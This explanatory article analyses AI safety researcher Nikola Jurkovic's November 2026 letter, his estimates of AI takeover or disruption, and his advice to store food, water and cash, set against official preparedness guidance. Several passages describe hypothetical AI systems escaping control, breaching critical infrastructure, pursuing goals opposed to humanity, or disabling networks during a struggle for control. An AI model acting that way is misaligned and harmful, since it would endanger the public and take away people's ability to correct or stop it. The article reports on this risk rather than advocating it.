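# Nikola Jurkovic's November 2026 advice to keep two weeks of food and water, and some cash

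## What the letter says and what it tells families to do

Nikola Jurkovic is an AI safety researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for serious risks. On 26 November 2026, Thanksgiving Day, he posted an open letter on X titled "A Warning About AI to My Loved Ones". He warned that AI might take over or badly disrupt everyday life before the end of 2027. Unless the world deliberately slows the development of the most capable AI systems, he wrote, there is a roughly even chance that humanity will be destroyed or disempowered before the end of 2030. He told families to keep about two weeks of food and water at home, along with some cash.

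The advice on food, water and cash is easy to misquote, and so are the two estimates. Small changes in wording alter what a household would buy and how likely it would think it is to need the supplies.

### A personal letter from a METR employee

News reports differ slightly on whom the letter addresses. *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026) describes an open letter to Jurkovic's family. *La aterradora carta de un especialista de IA a su familia* (RT en Español, 2026), from the Russian state broadcaster's Spanish service, describes it as addressed to family and friends, which fits "loved ones" better. Jurkovic published the letter for anyone to read, and some of its requests make sense only for a wider public.

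Jurkovic almost certainly did not write the letter on behalf of METR. He posted it from an account in his own name, addressed it to people close to him, and offered the numbers in it as personal assessments. Faisal says Jurkovic works at METR but attributes none of the claims to it. RT en Español does not mention METR.

His job still matters to how a reader takes the letter, because METR works on the developments that worry him. One of its reports that month covered the acceleration of AI research and development, in which AI speeds up the making of better AI. Mowshowitz (2026) ranked that report among the three big stories of the week in *AI #194*, part of a weekly newsletter on the field. Jurkovic is therefore close to the evidence, but his probabilities are not METR findings.

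### The warnings

RT took its headline from Jurkovic's statement that this was the first Thanksgiving on which he was not sure of reaching the next one. Faisal paraphrases this as doubt about whether Jurkovic's family will live to see the next Thanksgiving. RT's Spanish text uses "we", which could mean the family or everyone.

As evidence from the present, Jurkovic noted that people had used AI systems to hack several companies during 2026, with mostly financial damage so far. He thought 2027 could be worse and could include mass casualties. At the end of October, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #192* that security testers and well-meaning hackers had carried out most of the important hacks, so no major damage had followed, but he expected that luck to run out. In the hack that alarmed him most, testers got into the internal Slack messaging of Anthropic, a leading AI company, through flaws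 in other firms' software. Other hackers were criminals, and some demanded a huge ransom from a company called GMO, which refused to pay.

None of that comes close to mass casualties. Jurkovic's case rests on what more capable systems could do, and he thinks AI could surpass the smartest humans as early as 2027. According to Faisal, he named three scenarios as the most dangerous:

- An AI system spirals out of control and breaks into critical infrastructure, the systems that daily life depends on, such as power, water, payments, communications and transport.
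- People with bad intentions use AI to help build biological weapons.
- Political and business leaders hand too much decision-making power to machines.

RT en Español lists the same dangers but presents them as examples, so the list may not be complete. A break-in at a power company could cut off a town's electricity overnight. Leaders could also hand over their decisions to AI systems for years while every shop stayed open, and the result could still be a loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Stored food would clearly be useful in the power cut, but it would hardly help with this kind of loss of control.

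Jurkovic expected upheaval even if humanity avoids catastrophe. He predicted that most of today's jobs could disappear within a decade, leaving a majority of the world unemployed. He also wrote that AI could derail people's plans for education, careers and starting a family within one to five years. This upheaval would last longer than any other hardship in the letter short of catastrophe, and two weeks of groceries would not relieve it.

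### The two estimates

Jurkovic gave probabilities for two separate outcomes. The 2027 estimate is a 5 to 20% chance that people will be unable to celebrate the holidays at the end of that year. According to Faisal, the cause could be either a takeover by an AI system that nobody can control or severe disruption to daily life.

Jurkovic's 2027 estimate gives one range for takeover or disruption, and the reports don't divide it between the two. The top of the range, 20%, could be 15 points of takeover and 5 of disruption, or the reverse. Supplies would help mainly with disruption, so the estimate is not a 5 to 20% chance of needing them. Faisal's own summary at the head of the article could lead readers to that mistake, because it gives a 5 to 20% chance of "major disruption" and doesn't mention takeover.

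"Not able to celebrate the holidays" is also a loose test. The vivid wording suits a letter to relatives, but it doesn't specify how many people would have to miss the holidays, or how completely. Many governments restricted Christmas gatherings in December 2020, so a literal reader could say that winter met the test. Jurkovic evidently meant something bigger, since he warned that 2027 could bring an event "much more disruptive than COVID".

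A more precise version of the 2030 estimate survives in Jurkovic's original English. "Absent a substantial deliberate slowdown of frontier AI development", he wrote, the chance of humanity being destroyed or disempowered by the end of 2030 is "similar to that of a coin toss". Disempowerment here means that humanity survives but no longer decides its own future. RT translates this as humanity ceding control, which sounds more voluntary than the original. The estimate covers destruction and disempowerment together, so it is not an even chance of extinction.

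The opening condition is the part that gets lost. The headline of Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026), a story from the Indian news agency ANI, has the 50% without the condition. What Jurkovic gave was a conditional probability, the chance of the outcome if no such slowdown happens. His overall probability would also depend on how likely he thinks a slowdown is and how much risk would remain after one. Write *s* for the chance of a slowdown and *r* for the risk that remains if it happens:

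overall risk = 0.5 × (1 − *s*) + *r* × *s*

If *s* were 40% and *r* were 10%, the overall risk would be 34%. These values are invented, and Jurkovic may hold quite different ones. His coin-toss figure is a different quantity from his overall expectation, and it is higher whenever a slowdown is possible and would reduce the danger.

The 2027 and 2030 estimates only partly overlap. An AI takeover in 2027 would count towards both. A month-long collapse of power and payments in December 2027, followed by recovery, would count only towards the 2027 estimate, since humanity would be neither destroyed nor disempowered. A takeover in 2029 would count only towards the 2030 estimate. The 2027 estimate, as reported, also has no slowdown condition.

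Paul Christiano, an AI researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, used the same pair of numbers in a talk that Wilkins (2026) reported ten days before the letter, in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year*. Christiano gave a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year AI problems would stop people from going about life normally, because they were dead, enslaved or caught in the collateral damage. He also called an AI takeover a coin flip if developers build as fast and as carelessly as they can. His 20% matches the top of Jurkovic's range and likewise combines takeover with lesser disruption, but it covers only misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend. Disruption in Jurkovic's sense could presumably also come from human attackers using AI.

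Jurkovic presented both estimates as his own judgement, not as established probabilities. According to Faisal, Jurkovic has previously acknowledged that he sees higher risks than many of his peers.

### The supplies advice

Faisal paraphrases the advice to families in one sentence, saying that they should have "about two weeks' worth of food and water" in the house, plus "some physical cash" in case online banking fails. RT en Español gives the same advice in the same order, but omits "about", recommending two weeks of food and water and cash on hand in case digital banking is interrupted.

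In both versions, the two weeks apply only to the food and water. Jurkovic suggests keeping some cash in the house for a separate reason, and gives no amount or duration. The common shorthand, "two weeks of food, water and cash", is therefore wrong. It implies that a family should keep two weeks' spending in banknotes, which for many households is a large sum to have at home.

His reason for keeping cash was also narrow. Online banking might stop working, and people whose cards and apps had failed could still buy things with notes. He was worried about access to money, not about whether deposits were safe or money would keep its value. He doesn't tell anyone to empty a savings account in either report.

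The letter offers a rule of thumb. Neither report gives a litre figure for the water or a shopping list, or mentions medicines or batteries. Neither ties the two weeks to a particular scenario. RT puts the remark about an event worse than COVID directly after the supplies, which makes the food and water look like preparation for that event. In Faisal's account, the same remark appears several paragraphs before the supplies, beside the 2027 estimate. The order in RT may just be the journalist's arrangement.

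### What else he asked for

Most of Jurkovic's requests to readers were political. He asked for strict international rules to slow the AI race and allow time to study the dangers. Without such rules, he argued, self-improving systems could keep accelerating beyond human control. He urged people to raise the matter with their political representatives. He also wanted more people to work on AI safety, though the reports differ on whom he was addressing. In Faisal, he urges readers to encourage scientists, engineers, economists and philosophers to take up the work, while in RT en Español he asks the specialists themselves to devote their careers to it.

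A statement from July 2026 gives background on why he wanted the rules to be international. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, argues that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone. The employees added that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to set the pace deliberately, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. Jurkovic went further by asking for rules that would slow development, rather than only the tools to make a slowdown possible. If the employees are right that those tools are missing, the condition on his 2030 estimate, "absent a substantial deliberate slowdown", describes the course the world was already on.

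Governments are due to discuss such issues at the second annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, about seven months before the holidays in the 2027 estimate.

The supplies advice is minor by comparison. The political requests aim to prevent a disaster, while the food, water and cash are for getting through a limited one at home. The coverage gives a rough idea of the advice's place in the letter. ANI's summary line in Deccan Chronicle presents the letter as a warning about human survival, critical infrastructure and livelihoods, and doesn't mention supplies. Faisal's twelve-paragraph article covers the advice in one sentence.

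## Which disruptions in 2027 the supplies could help with

Most press accounts of the letter give Jurkovic's reason for keeping cash, that online banking might stop, but no reason for the food and water. Akila News' *AI સુરક્ષા સંશોધકની સનસનાટીભરી ચેતવણી*, an article in a Gujarati daily, does give one. It says that if an AI system gets out of control or a serious technical fault occurs, banking, the power grid and digital payments could stall, and a family might have only the cash and groceries at home to live on. This may be the newspaper's own explanation. The article also misreports the 2027 estimate as a claim that 5 to 20% of people could go without a holiday, and it applies the two weeks to the cash as well, so it is poor evidence of Jurkovic's wording. Its reasoning is still sensible, and anyone judging the advice on food and water has to work out in much the same way how the dangers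 Jurkovic named could empty shops, cut off water or stop card payments.

The supplies can help only when a household temporarily can't get something it normally buys or receives through a pipe, and can live safely at home until the service returns or outside help comes. Some of the dangers Jurkovic warns about would cause a temporary shortage like this, but others would cause no shortage or a permanent one.

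### The case for keeping supplies

Jurkovic says AI could make the hacks of 2027 much worse than those of 2026. A family can't prevent such attacks, probably won't get any warning, and can't know whether they will hit power, water, payments or shops. Food and water at home would help in many of these cases. They are also cheap to keep, because a family that buys tins and pasta it already likes will eventually eat them.

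The family does have to buy the supplies in advance. In March 2020 British shops ran short of pasta and toilet paper, although factories were still making both. Kantar, a market research firm, found that only about 3% of people buying dry pasta had taken home extraordinary quantities. Most shoppers had bought a few extra items and gone to the shops more often, and millions of these small purchases emptied the shelves. A family that stocks up in a quiet month leaves enough for everyone else and can avoid a later rush. Jurkovic published the letter thirteen months before the end of 2027, which leaves time to buy a few tins at a time. He doesn't make this argument in the press accounts, but it is probably the best one for acting early on a warning that may prove wrong.

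Other people in AI had already given similar advice. *AI Experts Already Doomsday Prepping* (Landymore, 2026) reported a checklist from Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI research company Elicit. Stuhlmüller was preparing for cyberattacks on financial systems, power grids and the internet. He recommended weeks of food and water, enough cash for a few weeks' spending, a battery, a generator, solar panels, a satellite internet terminal and a hand-crank radio. Nothing on Jurkovic's shorter list provides light, heat or news. The same week, Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water* reported a warning that such outages could come within a year.

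This agreement is weaker support than independent judgments would be, since AI researchers follow the same incidents and share many assumptions. Landymore also cites the security firm CrowdStrike, which found nearly 90% more AI-enabled attacks than a year earlier. That increase shows that attackers are using AI more often, but not that they can cause a citywide blackout.

### A breach of critical infrastructure

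Jurkovic wrote that an AI system could spiral out of control and breach critical infrastructure. Jagran's *एआई हो रहा बेकाबू* (2026), a Hindi newspaper account, more specifically names the systems that operate essential services as the target. These computers open valves, switch circuits and set pump speeds. An intruder could use them to shut a service down, or the operators might shut it down themselves because they no longer trusted the readings. How a shutdown would then affect a household's food and water is inference, though engineers understand the steps well.

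Electricity is the worst service to lose because almost everything else runs on it. Electric pumps move water through treatment works and up into the towers and hilltop reservoirs that feed many taps by gravity. In a power cut, treatment works can start diesel generators and the towers keep draining into the pipes, so many homes have water for hours or days. People who have a private well, or who live on the upper floors of a building with its own electric pump, may lose water at once. As the pressure falls, dirty water can seep into the pipes through cracks. The water company then tells customers to boil their water, which is hard for people with electric cookers and no power, so bottled water is useful even while the taps still run.

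A card payment depends on several companies responding within seconds. The shop's terminal sends a request over the internet or a phone line to a payment processor, which passes it through a card network such as Visa to the customer's bank. The bank checks the account and sends approval back along the same route. A failure anywhere on that route can cause the card to be refused. Card networks can still approve purchases for a bank that has stopped responding, and some terminals store payments to send later, but banks and shops limit how much money they will risk this way.

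Shop deliveries depend on electricity and ordering software. Supermarkets keep little stock beyond what is on the shelves. The tills record each sale, software orders replacements from a warehouse, and lorries bring them, often every day. In a power cut, the tills stop recording sales, the warehouse freezers start to warm and most filling stations can't pump diesel. An attack on the ordering software could also leave shops empty while the power is on and the warehouse is full.

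In October 2026, according to Landymore, attackers raised refrigerator temperatures to as much as 50°C in hundreds of French grocery stores, which spoiled food and even started fires. The head of one chain, Intermarché, said it lost tens of millions of euros in a single day. Nobody knows who did it, and nobody has confirmed that AI played a part. Landymore thinks it likely because so many programmers use AI, but that would be true of almost any attack. The incident is good evidence that someone can remotely spoil food in many shops at once, but much weaker evidence that families would run short, since tins, rice and pasta don't need refrigerators.

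Power, phones, fuel and water also depend on one another during repairs. Engineers restarting a grid need to talk to each other, but many mobile phone masts have batteries that last only a few hours. Generators at waterworks, hospitals and bank data centres burn diesel, which lorries bring from depots that use electric pumps. A failure often stays within one system until the other systems' backup batteries and fuel tanks run out, and then it spreads. Most large blackouts end within days, before the worst of this happens.

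The kind of failure also decides which supplies are useful. Cash is most useful when electronic payments fail but the power stays on, because shops are still open and stocked, and customers whose cards are refused can pay in notes. This is the case Jurkovic had in mind, or close to it, since online banking and card payments can fail separately. Cash is much less useful in a blackout, when many shops close because their tills and lights have no power, and cash machines stop as well. People then have to rely mostly on food they have at home that they can eat cold or cook without mains power. A full freezer keeps food frozen for only about two days.

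Online banking could also stop without an attack. In *AI #195*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted another weekly rise in cyber incidents, some attributed to AI overloading a system or to a rushed security fix that crashed it. A bank might also have to choose between running an unsafe service and suspending it if somebody broke an encryption method it still relied on to keep messages secret and check who sent them. On 3 December, a week after Jurkovic's letter, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #197* that US security agencies and eight technology companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The link to banking is an inference, and Jurkovic can't have been relying on reports that came out after his letter, but the news does make his reason for keeping cash look less far-fetched.

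### A pandemic from a biological weapon

In the press accounts, Jurkovic applies the phrase "much more disruptive than COVID" to an event in 2027 without specifying its cause. He uses COVID as a measure of size, so the event may not involve disease, though a biological weapon could start a pandemic. COVID is still a useful test of the supplies advice because it disrupted daily life in almost every country and people remember what ran out.

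In March 2020 shoppers stripped shelves of toilet paper, pasta, flour and hand sanitiser. The British supermarket Sainsbury's limited customers to three of any grocery item, and the online grocer Ocado stopped taking new customers. American meat ran short later, because Covid-19 outbreaks among workers closed or slowed processing plants. By early May the industry was handling only about 60% of the previous year's volume of beef and pork, and some American supermarkets then limited meat purchases. The shortages were patchy, and shops nearly always had something else to sell.

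In March 2020, water, electricity and card payments kept working. Many shops preferred cards because staff didn't want to handle notes. A household with Jurkovic's supplies would have been glad of the food but probably wouldn't have used the water or cash.

The food would have been most valuable to people who had to stay at home. When one person developed symptoms, British rules that spring told the rest of the household to isolate for 14 days, which matches Jurkovic's two weeks, possibly by coincidence. With supermarket delivery slots fully booked, such a family needed either a neighbour to bring food or enough of it already at home. A stocked household could also avoid crowded shops in the first fortnight of an outbreak, when doctors may not yet know how the disease spreads or how deadly it is.

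An event "much more disruptive than COVID" could mean more deaths, longer restrictions, or the loss of services that COVID left running. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic led to about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, directly or indirectly, so a worse event would be terrible even if services kept running. But a household's supplies would matter most if those services failed. Power grids and waterworks rely on small numbers of specialists whom employers can't quickly replace. In 2020 New York's grid operator housed some of its control-room staff on site to keep them from catching the virus. A much deadlier disease could leave too many of these workers ill, or too frightened to come in. Power and water could then fail as they would after a cyberattack, and bottled water would become as important as food.

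In a pandemic, two weeks of food could feed a household while shops and governments organised safer ways of supplying people. It would not last through the whole pandemic. COVID disrupted life for more than two years, and the first vaccines took most of a year to arrive. In Britain, the government delivered its first food boxes to people at the highest medical risk within a week of the first national lockdown. A worse pandemic would make such deliveries harder to organise and more dangerous for the drivers, so a household couldn't count on getting food as quickly.

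### Handing power to machines, and losing jobs

According to Jagran, Jurkovic warned that leaders might carelessly hand power to machines, which might then achieve goals opposed to human existence. If, for example, a government let AI systems decide who gets benefits and companies let them decide whom to hire, people would lose control gradually, and there would be no particular day when a family needed its emergency food.

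Handing control to AI systems could lead to a shortage indirectly. A power company might let an AI system run its network, and the system might make a mistake that blacks out a region. The family would then need supplies, as in any other blackout. If AI systems turned against people, the result would be a takeover. It makes sense to count these outcomes only as a blackout and a takeover, since also counting them under leaders' decisions would exaggerate how often the supplies might be needed.

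The mass job loss that Jurkovic predicted would leave families short of money even while the banks were working, unlike a cyberattack that stopped card payments. Two weeks of stored food would save a family about 4% of one year's grocery bill, once. It might also help during the wait for a first benefit payment. In Britain, people who claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, usually wait five weeks for their first payment, so the food would cover less than half of that time.

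Cash would add nothing, since moving money from a bank account to a drawer doesn't make a family richer. Akila News also says Jurkovic thinks money could mean something quite different if business and government broke down, but neither Faisal nor RT en Español reports this. If it is his view, it is another reason to treat the cash only as cover for a short interruption.

### An AI takeover

Brown (2026) reported in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that some people in the industry fear an AI takeover could wipe out humanity within the decade. Food, water and cash would not protect anyone from that, because staying indoors for two weeks would not stop an AI system able to defeat governments and armies.

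A takeover might also permanently disempower humanity without causing any shortage. AI systems need electricity and data centres, so one that had seized control might well keep the grid running and keep alive the people who maintain it. Supplies would be most useful during a struggle for control, in which people shut down networks to stop an AI system, or the system disabled them first. A family could live on its stores for two weeks of such a struggle, but the stores wouldn't affect who won. All of this is speculation and goes well beyond the press accounts of the letter.

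It may seem odd to warn people that AI could take over and then recommend tinned food. But advice that is useless in the worst case can still be sound, because the worst case isn't the only one. The value of keeping supplies can be written as a sum:

value = *p*₁*b*₁ + *p*₂*b*₂ + … − *c*

Each *p* is the chance of one kind of disruption, the matching *b* is how much the supplies would help if it happened, and *c* is the cost of keeping them. For a takeover, *b* is close to zero, so the term is close to zero however likely a takeover is.

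In an example with invented figures, two neighbours agree that there is a 3% chance of a long blackout, and that supplies would be worth $1,000 to each of them if it came. One puts the chance of a takeover at 1% and the other at 15%. For both, the blackout adds $30 to the expected value of the supplies (0.03 × $1,000) and the takeover adds nothing, so they have the same reason to store supplies despite their disagreement. Similarly, people wear seat belts even though a belt wouldn't save them in the worst crashes.

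Fear of a takeover is therefore no reason to buy supplies, and a family that felt safer from extinction after buying them would have misunderstood the letter. The food, water and cash are worth keeping only if they would help enough in the milder disruptions.

Jurkovic named the dangers behind each row of the table below, but what the supplies would do in each is inference.

| Scenario | What a household loses | What food does | What water does | What cash does | What the supplies cannot do |
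|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure breach: payments fail, power stays on | Use of cards and banking apps | Reduces the need to shop | Little, since taps still run | Pays for goods in open shops | Pay bills that people can only settle online |
| Infrastructure breach: long power cut | Light, refrigeration, often heating, then perhaps tap water | Feeds the family if it needs no refrigerator or mains power | Replaces unsafe or missing tap water | Helps only where shops can open | Provide heat, light, medicines or news |
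| Infrastructure breach: shop systems or deliveries fail | Fresh food first, then other groceries | Covers the gap until deliveries resume | Little, unless water also fails | Little, since there is less to buy | Last through a long breakdown in supply |
| Pandemic from a biological weapon | Safe access to shops, and perhaps services if key workers stay away | Lets the family stay at home for about two weeks | Matters if waterworks fail | Matters if payments fail | Treat the disease or last until it ends |
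| Leaders hand too much power to machines | A say in decisions, gradually | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Restore human control |
| Mass job loss | Income | Saves about two weeks' grocery spending, once | Nothing | Nothing beyond the family's existing savings | Replace a wage |
| AI takeover | Control of the future, and possibly life | At most, feeds the family during a struggle | At most, the same | Almost nothing | Protect anyone or affect the outcome |

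## How the advice compares with official emergency guidance

Jurkovic's advice is mostly ordinary prudence, even for someone who thinks he is wrong about AI. Governments and relief charities have told households for decades to keep food, water and cash at home. Everything he named appears on official lists, but two weeks is longer than most governments ask for.

### How long the supplies should last

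The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) publishes the US government's list, *Build A Kit*, on its public advice site, Ready.gov, and last updated it on 1 July 2025. FEMA recommends keeping enough non-perishable food and water for "several days", with one US gallon (3.8 litres) of water per person per day for drinking and sanitation. Skinner (2026), who compared official advice in *Doomsday Readiness* nine days before the letter, says this means at least three days in practice.

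The American Red Cross's *Emergency Kit Check List* lists three days of water, at the same gallon a day. The Red Cross's fuller guidance recommends three days of supplies for an evacuation and two weeks of food and water at home. This distinction explains much of the gap between Jurkovic's advice and FEMA's. Jurkovic was describing supplies kept at home. On Ready.gov, FEMA tells people to pack a kit into one or two containers they can carry in case they have to leave quickly, and two weeks of water is too heavy to carry.

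Other American authorities also recommend preparing for up to two weeks. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends storing at least three days of water, and two weeks' worth if possible. Oregon and Washington ask residents to be ready to manage on their own for two weeks because a big earthquake off the coast could destroy roads and bridges and cut towns off.

According to Skinner, the European Union recommends supplies for at least 72 hours, Sweden for at least a week, and Germany for ten days when possible. The EU figure comes from the European Commission's March 2025 preparedness strategy, which addresses war, sabotage, natural disasters and pandemics. Sweden began sending its advice to every household in November 2024, in a brochure on what to do in a crisis or war. Germany's civil protection office used to recommend 14 days, the same as Jurkovic.

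Britain advises households to keep three days of supplies. The Cabinet Office launched a three-year campaign called Be Ready on 22 October, five weeks before the letter (*Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared*, 2026). Its main example of an emergency is severe weather, after a stormy winter and a summer of wildfires. The Cabinet Office says France, Ireland and the Netherlands also recommend three days.

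| Source of advice | How long | Water per person per day | Cash | Main hazards in mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Several days, at least three | 3.8 litres | Yes, no amount | Any disaster |
| American Red Cross | Three days to carry, two weeks at home | 3.8 litres | Yes, no amount | Any disaster, including power cuts |
| Sweden | At least a week | 3 litres | About a week's spending | War, severe weather, cyberattacks |
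| Germany | Ten days if possible | 2 litres | Yes, no amount | Floods, storms, power cuts, war |
| Netherlands | 72 hours | 3 litres | €70 per adult, €30 per child | Power and payment failures, cyberattacks |
| United Kingdom | Three days | 3 litres | Yes, no amount | Severe weather |
| European Union | At least 72 hours | No figure | No figure | War, sabotage, disasters, pandemics |
| Jurkovic | About two weeks | No figure | "Some" | AI takeover or disruption |

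The American lists, the British announcement and the Dutch advice on cash don't mention AI. They don't need to, because emergency planners mostly prepare households for losing a service, whatever the cause. For example, a family without running water needs the same bottled water whether a storm or a cyberattack cut off the supply.

The closest precedent for a danger that begins in software is the year 2000 problem, or Y2K, when people feared that computers would misread the new date and bring down banks and utilities. The American Red Cross advised people at the time to keep supplies for several days to a week. James Kendra, who directs the Disaster Research Center at the University of Delaware, made the same comparison when Skinner interviewed him about a run of technology outages in November 2026. He said "three days is not enough" and wanted households to think about managing for longer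 without electricity, water, gas or a telephone.

Kendra's view supports storing more than FEMA's minimum, though he named no figure and wasn't commenting on the letter. The official periods are also shorter partly because an agency advising a whole country has to choose a target that people with little money or space can reach, while Jurkovic was writing to people he knew.

Two weeks is therefore at the upper end of normal advice, and a family in Oregon that already follows its state's guidance doesn't need to buy anything more. But an agency's recommendation to keep ten days of food in case of floods doesn't support his forecasts, including the 5 to 20% chance of a ruined Christmas.

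### Why central banks want people to hold cash

The most detailed official advice on cash is Dutch. De Nederlandsche Bank's *Think ahead, also for payments* (2025) recommends keeping €70 per adult and €30 per child, enough for 72 hours. The recommendation comes from a national forum that the bank chairs, whose members include other banks, shops and consumer groups, though people often call it the central bank's. Guilbert (2025) reported that geopolitical tension and cyber threats prompted the recommendation.

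The central bank's public explanation, *Cash in your emergency kit*, uses more everyday examples, such as a power cut, a fault at one bank or a Wi-Fi failure. It suggests small notes and about 50 coins, because a shop whose customers all pay with large notes soon runs out of change. It also recommends having several ways to pay. For example, a couple with accounts at different banks can still pay if one bank's systems fail.

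This is very close to Jurkovic's reason for keeping cash. Unlike Jurkovic, the Dutch forum calls the electronic payment system very reliable and thinks a nationwide card failure is unlikely. It still recommends keeping cash because doing so costs a household almost nothing and the money can be spent later.

The European Central Bank's (ECB) September 2025 study, *Keep calm and carry cash*, covered the Greek debt crisis, the pandemic, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Demand for banknotes rises in such crises, partly because notes work without electricity or a network and partly because people find them reassuring. The study's figure of €70 to €100 per person comes from recommendations by authorities in the Netherlands, Austria and Finland, though The Connexion's *European Central Bank recommends keeping €70* presents it as the ECB's own advice.

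Central banks also benefit when people withdraw cash early, because cash machines run out if millions of people use them on the same day. In 1999 the US Federal Reserve ordered about $50 billion in extra notes in case Americans withdrew money before Y2K. The Dutch central bank says it could supply everyone who began building up the recommended sum, and that there is no hurry.

Sums this small only cover an interruption in payments. In The Straits Times' *Does the AI panic mean it’s time to stash cash* (2026), the columnist Claer Barrett also imagines criminals using AI to crack encryption and drain people's accounts. If that happened, a few hundred euros in cash would buy food that week but wouldn't replace lost savings.

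### A family of four for 14 days

With the official figures, Jurkovic's rule of thumb can be made into a shopping list, here for a family of two adults and two children. The calorie figure is from German guidance for adults, so it is more than young children need.

| Supply | Official figure per person | Family of four |
|---|---|---|
| Water, US figure | 3.8 litres a day | 212 litres for 14 days |
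| Water, British and Swedish figure | 3 litres a day | 168 litres for 14 days |
| Water, German figure | 2 litres a day | 112 litres for 14 days |
| Food | 2,200 kilocalories a day | 123,200 kilocalories for 14 days |
| Cash, Dutch figure | €70 per adult and €30 per child for three days | €200 for three days, or €933 at the same rate for 14 |

The American figure for water is highest because it includes some washing. Water is the hardest part of the advice to follow. The family would need nine 25-litre containers, each weighing about 25 kg when full, and many flats have nowhere sensible to put them. The German figure requires half as much water, but leaves little for hygiene.

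Food is easier. About 18 kg of rice, pasta and oats, 105 ordinary tins and 3 kg of peanut butter would supply roughly 123,000 kilocalories. Rice and pasta need cooking, though, and the British checklist specifies food that doesn't. A family with an electric cooker would do better to replace some of the rice and pasta with crackers, cereal and more tins.

The supplies would fill about 0.4 cubic metres, the size of a cupboard one metre wide, half a metre deep and 80 cm high. At typical American supermarket prices, they would cost very roughly $300, with $220 for food and $80 for water. Filling clean containers from the tap would save most of the $80. Most families already have several days of food at home, so they would have less to buy.

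The €933 is probably too much cash. Jurkovic didn't say the cash should last two weeks. The Dutch allowance also includes food and water, which this family would already have, so €200 might last them well beyond three days.

### What the letter leaves out

The most serious omission from the advice is medicine. About half of Americans take a prescription medicine every day, according to *Build A Kit*, and an emergency can close pharmacies or stop them refilling prescriptions. For someone with diabetes or epilepsy, a two-week supply of medicine matters far more than stored food. It can also take longer to build up, because insurers often refuse to pay for early refills.

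Ready.gov also lists a torch, spare batteries, a first aid kit, a phone charger with a backup battery, and a battery-powered or hand-crank radio. A radio may be the only way to hear that tap water is unsafe when the phone network is down. The list includes a manual can opener, and a family with 105 tins might struggle without one. Parents of babies need formula and nappies, and pets need food and water.

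Some useful preparation costs nothing. Kendra and his colleague Tricia Wachtendorf recommend keeping a printed list of phone numbers in case a phone dies, since few people remember any. In Britain, people who may need extra help can join the Priority Services Register so that gas, water and electricity companies know who they are.

Jurkovic understandably left a 30-item checklist out of a letter to his loved ones. But a reader who bought only what he named would have the heaviest supplies and could still lack the item they needed most.

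### How many households already have supplies

Good figures on how many people keep emergency supplies are scarce. According to an archived 2016 CDC page, *Gather Emergency Supplies*, about half of American adults lacked the resources and plans for an emergency. The figure is ten years old, and because it combines supplies with plans, it doesn't show how many people had even three days of water.

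In February 2026, De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, reported a survey of more than 1,700 consumers in *Majority of consumers aware of advice on cash for emergencies*. The survey found that 71% knew of the advice to keep cash at home for emergencies and 58% had the recommended amount. Among those with less, one in three hadn't got around to it yet.

NL Times' *Nearly one in ten Dutch consumers keep no cash at home* splits the 58% into 19% who held exactly the recommended sum and 39% who held more. Many of the second group would probably have kept cash at home without the campaign, so the 58% doesn't measure its effect. Still, keeping three days of cash is already normal in the Netherlands, one of the countries where people use cash least, while keeping two weeks of water must be much rarer.

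### Whether stockpiling empties the shops

The obvious objection to the letter is that if everyone followed its advice, shops would run out, and people who couldn't afford to buy early would suffer most. The British government came close to testing this a month before the letter, when it told the whole country to stock up.

Shoppers responded at once by buying more supplies. EconoTimes' *UK Shoppers Buy More Emergency Supplies After Readiness Campaign* (2026) cites figures from Worldpanel, a market research firm, for the ten days from 22 October. Sales of bottled water were up 67% on the same days in 2025, hand sanitiser 83%, and tinned and jarred goods 37%. West (2026), in *Downing Street’s ‘Be Ready’ campaign drives sales boost for non-perishables*, reported that official retail data for October also showed stockpiling.

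Worldpanel's Fraser McKevitt called this measured preparation rather than panic buying, a conclusion also reported in *Bottled water sales up 67 per cent after Be Ready campaign launch* (Ingham, 2026). About 400,000 more people a day were buying tinned meat, but the typical pack stayed at around 500 grams. Total grocery sales in the four weeks to 1 November were only 2.2% higher than a year earlier, while prices rose 2.6%, so families were evidently buying different things rather than stockpiling large amounts.

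Even small extra purchases were enough to empty shelves in March 2020. Carey (2026), in *Beans, water and radios sell out after UK’s stockpile warning*, reported shortages by 27 October. Focal Systems, a company that monitors supermarket shelves, found that gaps for long-life milk had tripled by 28 October compared with the day before the campaign. Gaps for bottled water nearly doubled, but those for tinned food stayed close to the seasonal norm. Storms that week may have caused some of these gaps. The campaign probably caused patchy shortages of water and milk, but they were much milder than those of 2020.

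Americans grew more alarmed in November. Microsoft's email failed on the 12th, a telecommunications fault grounded all flights on the 13th, and several banks had trouble days later. Officials denied that these were cyberattacks, but Ma (2026), in *Even FEMA officials are worried about the string of outages*, reported that one FEMA official had withdrawn extra cash. CBS News' *Costco sees surge in panic buying after string of tech outages* (2026) cited analysts at Mizuho Securities, who said people were rushing to buy generators and other emergency goods. Wilkins (2026), in *The Public Is Prepping for Disaster*, reported that generators were selling out on Costco's website while doomsday rumours spread online.

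710 WOR's *Tech Outages Spur Panic Buying At Costco* (2026) attributes a widely reported 11 to 12% rise in Costco's late-October sales to the outages, which hadn't happened yet. October's wave of hacks might have caused some of that rise. Jurkovic's letter caused neither the rise nor the rush in mid-November, because he didn't post it until November 26. It reached people who were already nervous, which made it more important not to buy everything in one weekend.

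A shop can meet extra demand more easily if customers spread out their purchases. If 200 customers each buy 40 extra bottles of water in the same week, the shop needs 8,000 more bottles than usual. If they spread those purchases over 20 weeks, it needs 400 more a week, and its ordering system has time to adjust.

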